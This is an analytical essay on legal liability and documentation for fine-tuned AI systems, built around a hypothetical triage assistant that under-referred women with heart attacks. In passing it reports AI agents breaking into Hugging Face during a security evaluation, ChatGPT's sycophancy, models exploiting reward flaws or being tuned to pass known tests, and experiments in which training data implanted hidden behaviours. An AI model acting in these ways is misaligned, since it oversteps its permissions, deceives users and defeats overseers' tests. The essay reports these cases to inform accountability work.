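The vendor can try to disprove any of these presumptions. They should help her more against a company that hides its records than against one that never kept them, because a company can disclose only what it has. If the vendor deleted the 8,000 conversations before the dispute began, she might have to rely on the fourth step. The disclosure rule applies to defendants, so she might need to sue the original developer to see its instructions to contractors.

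Several companies can be "jointly and severally" liable for the same damage, according to the *EU Product Liability Directive 101 chart*, so she can collect the full amount from any of them without working out each one's share of the blame. If a court awarded her €300,000 against both the vendor and the developer, and the vendor had gone bankrupt, the developer would have to pay it all.

Discrimination and purely financial losses don't by themselves create liability under the Directive. A woman who received the same bad advice but suffered no injury would have no claim under it, and neither would a bank customer who lost money because of a misrouted fraud report. They would need to rely on other laws, such as contract, data-protection or equality law.

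The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make it easier to sue over AI when somebody was at fault, but withdrew it in 2025. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who works on AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that lawmakers disagree about reviving such rules. One Green member argued that people don't consider a dangerous product, such as an exploding phone charger, innovative.

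### Who counts as the provider under the AI Act

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems are meant to prevent injuries. Emergency patient triage is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and some medical software is high-risk because it is a medical device. The provider of such a system must check its training data for problems such as bias and document where the data came from and how people labelled it. These rules could therefore require the vendor to describe its 8,000 conversations to regulators, but not to the public.

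The rules don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them until December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Chaturvedi and colleagues wrongly state that they have applied since August 2026. A system already on the market when the rules take effect is mostly exempt until its design changes significantly, though public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030. If the vendor launches before the deadline and doesn't significantly change the design, it may never have to write the documentation for a private clinic.

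Under Article 25 of the Act, another company takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The vendor is a provider anyway, because it developed the assistant and sells it. But if the clinic had used an ordinary office chatbot for triage, the clinic would probably have become the provider.

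The original provider would then no longer be the provider of that system, but it would have to help the clinic. Under the July amendment, this help includes sharing technical documentation, known limitations and ways the system can fail, and giving access for testing. The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly stating in advance, possibly in a single sentence in the terms of use, that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

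A separate rule requires suppliers of models and other components to agree in writing with the high-risk system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model, so the developer of the triage assistant's base model would have this duty. It is unclear how this would work in practice, because the vendor may have downloaded the model without contacting the developer.

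The amendment also lets companies use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to check for bias when this is strictly necessary, but it doesn't require the clinic to check. This permission would matter if the assistant were failing an ethnic minority instead of women.

### Negligence and component suppliers in the United States

In the United States, the injured woman would rely mainly on state law. To win a negligence claim, she would have to prove that a company owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and injured her as a result. Courts also ask whether the company could have foreseen the danger. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst's argument that many AI errors are unforeseeable unless the system is transparent or explainable.

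The vendor would struggle to make that argument here. Doctors have long known that heart attack symptoms can differ between men and women, and the vendor could have tested the assistant on both before selling it. Since 2023, researchers have also reported that even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. The clinic might have to explain why it waited a year to check the results.

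The original developer would have a better defence. Many state courts draw on the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of American law. Under it, a component supplier is liable if the component itself was defective, or if the supplier substantially took part in integrating it into a product and that integration made the product defective. A developer that only published a general-purpose model would probably be liable only if the model itself was defective. It might also be liable under the second rule if its engineers had helped the vendor choose the training conversations.

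A court considered this rule in an AI case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother sued the chatbot company Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her pursue the claim that Google was liable as a component supplier, because she had alleged that it took a substantial part in integrating its language models into the app. The judge didn't decide whether the allegation was true, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

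*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) presents a newer case, *People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, as a test of responsibility along the supply chain. California sued in November 2026 after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security evaluation. The state alleges that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times in *California sues OpenAI* (2026). The case could clarify what AI companies must foresee, but it will probably reveal less about adapted models because OpenAI both developed and ran the agents.

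American courts give people who sue broad access to evidence, including documents from companies they aren't suing. The woman could try to get the developer's instructions to contractors this way. But many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and an American court order might be hard to enforce in China.

### Contracts push the risk downstream

Companies also use contracts to decide who pays. Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, compared 14 policy documents from nine providers of AI coding tools. The providers usually let users own what the tools produce but make them responsible for checking it. The details vary:

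- Anthropic's consumer terms limit its total liability to $100 or the amount the customer paid, whichever is greater.
- Replit and Cursor require users to cover the company's losses from certain claims.
- OpenAI protects business customers against some claims about its models' output, but not if they switched off or ignored relevant safety features.

These documents cover coding tools and include consumer terms, so a medical vendor might negotiate better terms. A vendor that downloads an open-weight model has less to negotiate, because common open-source licences such as MIT offer no warranty. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan similarly leaves customers to bear the losses caused by their own AI agents.

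The injured woman hasn't agreed to the contract between the vendor and the developer, so it can't take away her rights. Under the EU Directive, a manufacturer also can't use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person. But the contract can determine who ultimately pays. If the vendor pays her €300,000 and then seeks half from the developer, the licence may prevent the vendor from recovering anything.

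### Who should bear the duties?

One approach puts most duties on the original developer. It usually has the most money and technical skill, and correcting a flaw in its model could improve every product built on it. But an open-weight developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, and Tse and colleagues point out that a fix works only if downstream developers choose to install it. In the triage case, the developer never saw the nurses' conversations and may not have known that the assistant existed. A developer that had to pay for every such product's mistakes might stop releasing weights.

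Another approach is to hold responsible whoever last modified the model. This is simple for the patient, who can find the vendor's name on the assistant. The vendor also chose the model's purpose and could have tested it on women. But the vendor can't inspect the original training data, and if it goes bankrupt, a patient with no claim against anyone else gets nothing.

Reed and colleagues prefer to divide responsibility according to what each company contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented, with the business using the AI still primarily responsible. The developer would answer for hiding known weaknesses, the vendor for its data, prompt and tests, and the clinic for supervision. EU data-protection law already divides responsibility in a similar way. Cobbe and colleagues explain that the EU's highest court has held that several organisations can be responsible for one chain of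 data processing, each typically only for the parts it influences.

Dividing responsibility this way requires good records. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes registering who controls each layer of a system, so that the company that controls a faulty layer is liable. That works when the fault lies in one layer, but in the triage test, 11 of the 18 lost referrals came from a combination of the prompt and the fine-tuning. Dividing responsibility by knowledge could also reward ignorance, because a vendor that never tests its assistant on women can honestly say it didn't know about the problem. The rule would have to count what a company could reasonably have found out.

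Shared responsibility seems best for preventing harm, but it would compensate patients poorly if they had to prove each company's share. The problem of many hands has led some scholars to argue for strict liability, according to Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship. The two approaches can be combined if the patient can recover the full amount from any liable company, and the companies then divide the cost according to what each controlled and should have known.

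The main objection to strict duties for downstream developers is that such duties would help large companies. If testing and paperwork cost €200,000 a year, that would be 10% of revenue for a vendor earning €2 million, but 0.01% for a company earning €2 billion. Small vendors might give up, leaving clinics to buy from the same few companies that supply the models. Cobbe and colleagues already see AI supply chains consolidating around Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

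But exempting the vendor would leave the injured woman with the cost of the vendor's mistake. Lawmakers can instead make the duties cheaper for small companies. The EU's July amendment provides a simplified documentation form for them, and they face lower maximum fines than large companies. Small suppliers of software components can also agree with the maker of the final product that the maker won't try to recover compensation from them.

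Legal duties on large model providers can help small vendors too. A small vendor usually depends on its provider far more than the provider depends on it, and often has to accept standard terms. It has little chance of negotiating for a list of the model's known weaknesses, so it benefits from a law that requires the provider to supply one.

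## What would an adequate record of fine-tuning contain?

An adequate record would let someone who wasn't there find out which model a developer started from, what it trained the model on, who judged the answers, how the result behaved and what has changed since. A developer can publish nearly all of this. Ai2 has done so for its Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 models, though when another company's model wrote the answers, Ai2's records can't trace them back any further than that model.

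### What Ai2 publishes

Tülu 3 is Ai2's fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The paper *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) lists the sources of all 939,344 prompts used for supervised fine-tuning, including 100,000 from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and 9,500 from a dataset that expert workers wrote. Ai2 released the datasets, the code, the training settings and the exact prompts that produced the synthetic data. The paper also explains that the team left out ShareGPT, a popular set of chatbot conversations, because the users who posted them had never agreed to let anyone train on them.

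That is enough to trace a single example. GPT-4o generated about 35,000 Python problems tailored to various imaginary people, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the solutions. For the preference data, four models typically answered each prompt, and GPT-4o scored every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions. The answer with the highest average became the preferred one, and a random lower-scoring answer became the rejected one. An investigator can read the instructions GPT-4o was given.

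The record for OLMo 3 goes further because Ai2 also pre-trained the model and published the pre-training data, about 6 trillion tokens. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the post-training of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on about 2.27 million demonstrations, up to 200,000 preference pairs and roughly 100,000 reinforcement-learning tasks. The paper links to the filtering scripts, which removed examples with unclear licences, heavy repetition, or reasoning that reflected "Chinese political values".

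The filter for political values was there because Chinese models wrote most of the answers. Alibaba's QwQ-32B wrote much of the mathematics and code, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the answers to the safety prompts. If OLMo 3 refuses a harmless medical question, an investigator might trace that to a refusal R1 wrote in the training data. But DeepSeek hasn't published R1's fine-tuning data, so the investigator couldn't find out where R1 learned to refuse.

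In the preference pairs, the preferred answer always came from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion. Ettinger and colleagues assumed that the bigger model's answer would usually be better, so nobody judged the individual pairs or gave reasons for preferring one answer to the other. The team also chose between final versions partly by asking informal "vibe-test" questions, a step that is hard to reproduce from data and code.

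Ai2 is a non-profit research institute with few of the commercial concerns that keep other developers from disclosing their fine-tuning data. In November 2024, none of the 50 highest-ranked models on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, had public post-training data, according to Lambert and colleagues. Ai2 also had no patients' conversations to protect. Its releases show that a complete record is technically possible, but not that every company should publish one.

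### Five proposed formats

Researchers have proposed several formats for partial records. The oldest is the datasheet, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues designed. It covers a dataset's origin, contents, intended uses and limitations, as Abraham and Bucknall explain. A datasheet would suit the triage vendor's 8,000 conversations, because they are a fixed file.

It suits reinforcement learning less well, because the model keeps generating new data. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document that developers update for as long as a system is in use. In it, developers explain what the reward measures, how they combined its parts, which important qualities they monitor without rewarding, and what would make them revise the report. A dated changelog records each update and the reason for it.

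A Reward Report would have been useful when ChatGPT began flattering its users. OpenAI would have had to write down how much weight it gave to thumbs-up ratings and which qualities it was monitoring outside the reward, and someone might have noticed that sycophancy was not among them. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) argues that such reports would also help courts decide who controlled what, for example by showing whether a company could have foreseen that its model would exploit a flaw in the reward.

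*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes the third format, a "safety card" that focuses on what a model inherits from other models. The developer names the base model and its version, lists any other models that influenced the new one, and ticks whether they wrote training examples, judged answers, or gave answers for the new model to imitate. The card also has spaces for the share of the training data that came from those models and for how much of any AI feedback a human checked. Anyone who fine-tunes the model is supposed to update the card and repeat the safety tests.

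Chae and colleagues examined the cards of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. They report that 75.2% contained safety-specific fields, and that popular models were no better documented than less popular ones. The 75.2% is probably too high, because the study searched for safety keywords and its list included words such as "environment" and "capabilities", which also appear in many cards with no safety information.

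Lists of components cover more of a model's development, but in less detail. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024), which followed a workshop organised by Mozilla and Columbia University, lists supervised fine-tuning data, preference data and system prompts separately, so a developer couldn't cover all three with the word "data". A machine-readable list could also be distributed with the model. Chae and colleagues suggest that hosting sites could automatically copy lineage information to each new derivative, which might stop the loss of detail along Hugging Face's family trees. However, the sites could copy only the information that someone had entered, and the AI bills of materials are half-empty.

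Abraham and Bucknall propose a set of triggers for updating the record. A provider would have to disclose changes to prompts and other components. It would also have to repeat its full safety evaluation if a change moved the model's test scores or refusals past a threshold or gave the model a new dangerous ability, and update its documentation if the model's answers to a large fixed set of prompts drifted far enough. The thresholds are only illustrations so far.

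Which model a company uses to measure the change matters as much as the threshold. In the triage case, the vendor's prompt lost 3 referrals with the original model and 14 with the fine-tuned one. With a threshold of 5, a vendor that tried the prompt only on the original model would conclude that it didn't need to do anything.

The table shows how each proposal handles the parts of a record that investigators have needed in earlier cases.

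| | Datasheet | Reward Report | Safety card | Component list | Change triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling instructions | Could fit under origin | No separate field | No | No | No |
| Who the raters were | Could fit under origin | Only through possible bias in measurement | Only whether human or AI | No | No |
| Graders and rewards | No | Yes, in detail | Names any AI that gave feedback | Reward model, if there is one | No |
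| System prompts | No | No separate field | Only whether the model leaks them | Yes | Yes, when they change |
| Few-shot examples | No | No | No | Only as part of a system prompt | Only as part of a system prompt |
| Models that wrote or judged data | Could fit under origin | No separate field | Yes, in detail | No | No |
| Changes after release | Limited | Yes | Yes, with a new card | No | Yes |

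The most serious gap is the lack of information about labelling instructions and raters. InstructGPT's contractors put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness because OpenAI told them to, but a developer could complete most of these forms without mentioning such an instruction.

### A record for the triage assistant

Here is a one-page record that the vendor of the clinic's triage assistant might have written before launch. The 8,000 conversations come from the earlier example, and the other details are invented.

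| Item | Entry | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Name and version of the open-weight model; 32 billion parameters; already instruction-tuned; hash of the downloaded files | Public |
| Inherited influences | Two larger models wrote part of the base model's post-training data; the share is unknown | Public |
| Training data | 8,000 conversations between nurses and patients at three clinics, 2021–2024; 4,500 of the patients were women; 260 conversations involved possible heart attacks | Public |
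| Labels | The decision of the nurse who handled the conversation (46 nurses in all): hospital, appointment or rest | Customers |
| Labelling instructions | The three clinics' triage guidelines, attached; only one mentions jaw pain | Customers |
| Checks on the labels | A doctor reviewed 400 and disagreed with 22; nobody compared any with patients' later medical records | Customers |
| Filtering | The vendor removed 1,300 conversations that were incomplete or about children, and deleted names | Customers |
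| Training method | Supervised fine-tuning with LoRA; rank 16; three passes; learning rate, seed and separate adapter file on record | Regulators and auditors |
| Heart-attack test | 100 messages from men and 100 from women. Original model sent 91 men and 88 women to hospital; finished assistant sent 90 and 71 | Public |
| Refusal test | 300 requests for dangerous medical advice. Original model refused 291; finished assistant refused 276 | Public |
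| Prompt changes | Three versions, with dates and reasons; version 3 added a rule about chest pain, and the vendor repeated both tests | Customers |
| Full prompts | The text of every version, including four worked examples | Regulators and auditors |
| Original conversations | Encrypted copy; an outside auditor holds a hash of the file | Regulators and auditors |
| Human checks | A duty nurse at the clinic reads every conversation that ends in advice to rest, and can overrule it | Public |
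| Responsible person | Anna Weber, the vendor's head of clinical safety, who can suspend the assistant; telephone number | Public |

The heart-attack test would probably have prevented the injury. A vendor that had to report results for men and women separately would have seen the gap before launch, and Weber would have had to fix it or explain why she hadn't. The entry on label checks is useful even though it records a failure. A clinic that read it would know the assistant had learned from the nurses' decisions, right or wrong, and could ask the vendor to check those decisions against medical records.

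The last two entries address a problem Chaturvedi and colleagues found in their review. Organisations often have no named person who answers for a system, and they promise human oversight without specifying who reviews what, or whether that person can overrule the system. The clinic would have to supply the entry on human checks, because the vendor doesn't control the clinic's staff.

The woman who was injured could read the public entries without asking anyone. The drawback of dividing the record by audience is that she still couldn't see the triage guidelines or the prompts, and might need a court order to get them. But she would know that these documents existed, which would make them easier to request.

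### Would the record be affordable and true?

Most of these entries take little work if the vendor writes them as it goes, because on the day of training it knows which files it used and which version of the prompt was running. The checks take more work. A doctor would need 20 hours to review 400 conversations at three minutes each. A medical vendor should be doing that review anyway, but fewer checks could be enough for a system that sorts complaints for a bank.

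Chae and colleagues concede that mandatory disclosures can burden companies, hide useful facts among useless ones and hurt competition. They reply that the people who read model cards are technically capable. That's a fair answer for a clinic's software team but not for its patients, so the public part should be short. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) add in *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* that one standard report could satisfy overlapping rules in several countries, which would help small firms more than separate forms would.

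Trade secrets are a modest problem for this vendor. A competitor can't train a triage model just by knowing that 260 conversations involved possible heart attacks. The prompts and conversations are worth copying, but only regulators and auditors see them. A leading lab would want to keep more entries private, such as its labelling instructions and lists of tasks, but it should still have to show them to an auditor.

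A company can also fill in every line without saying anything useful. Chae and colleagues complain of cards with warnings that a model "may generate harmful content" but no explanation of what anyone tested. Their own form partly allows the same problem, because a developer can tick "Mixed" for human and AI feedback whether AI supplied 1% of it or 99%, and is asked for exact shares only where they are available.

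Reporting requirements are harder for a company to evade when an outsider specifies the exact figures. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of social media companies, which for years chose what to count in their own reports. When EU law began to specify the figures, X had to disclose that it had more than 2,000 moderators whose primary language was English but no more than two each for Bulgarian, Croatian, Dutch and several other languages, a gap that a general promise to moderate content in every language would have hidden.

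False statements are harder to deal with. Chae and colleagues think selective disclosure is more difficult when a model's card, usage policy and licence all have to agree. That seems a weak safeguard, since the same company writes all three. They also suggest signing cards cryptographically. A signature can prove who wrote a card and that nobody has altered it since, but the card could have been false from the start. The hash in the vendor's record has the same limit. It would stop the vendor from swapping in a cleaner training file after a lawsuit, but it wouldn't prove that the doctor reviewed 400 conversations.

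An auditor with the data could check some claims by repeating the training. Supervised fine-tuning of the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 took Lambert and colleagues 50 hours on 64 chips, which would cost $6,400 at the $2 per chip-hour that Ettinger and colleagues use in their own estimate. The auditor shouldn't expect exactly the same score, because changing only the random seed moved that model's average between 70.0 and 72.6. A second run that scored 71 would be consistent with an accurate record, but a score of 60 would need an explanation.

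### Can a description of the data predict behaviour?

Knowing what kind of examples a fine-tuning dataset lacks is sometimes enough to guess which of the model's scores will be lower. When Lambert and colleagues left the safety examples out of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3's supervised fine-tuning, its safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7 and most other scores barely changed. Leaving out the mathematics data lowered its score on school arithmetic problems from 76.2 to 64.1.

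Side effects are less predictable. Removing the WildChat conversations, which were included to improve general chat, also raised the safety score slightly. Further supervised fine-tuning on a Qwen model's answers made OLMo 3 worse, but the same kind of answers improved it when the team used them as the preferred answers in preference pairs. The same description of the text would have fit both cases, so the vendor's record also needs to include the training method. In the experiments where a model picked up a love of cats from lists of numbers, a reader couldn't have predicted the effect even from the complete dataset.

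This is the best argument for the rival view that developers should spend their effort on testing the finished system instead of describing its data. Basdevant and colleagues argue that nobody can determine whether an AI system is safe by examining the model alone, because safety depends on where and how people use it. The triage case supports them, because most of the lost referrals came from the combination of the prompt and the fine-tuning, and no description of either would have revealed that. Testing can also expose a false record or an unannounced change by the company hosting the model.

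But testers find only what they think to look for. Testers who didn't know about the poisonous fish recipes in the earlier experiment, for example, would have had little reason to mention fishing. Companies can also tune a model to do well on known tests. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the tests regularly and keeping some of them secret. They also want legal protection for outsiders who test systems in good faith, since many providers' terms could be used against these testers.

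Interpreting test scores also requires a record of the fine-tuning data. Before training, Lambert and colleagues searched their datasets for questions that also appeared in their tests. In one mathematics dataset, 11.3% of the examples overlapped with a test, and the team removed those examples. A clinic comparing two vendors' heart-attack tests would need to know whether both vendors had done the same.

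Separate results for men and women are probably more useful to a clinic choosing an assistant than a long description of the training data, provided that the test messages weren't in those data. After an injury, the training data matter more, because the vendor can't correct the nurses' mistakes if it no longer has their 8,000 conversations.
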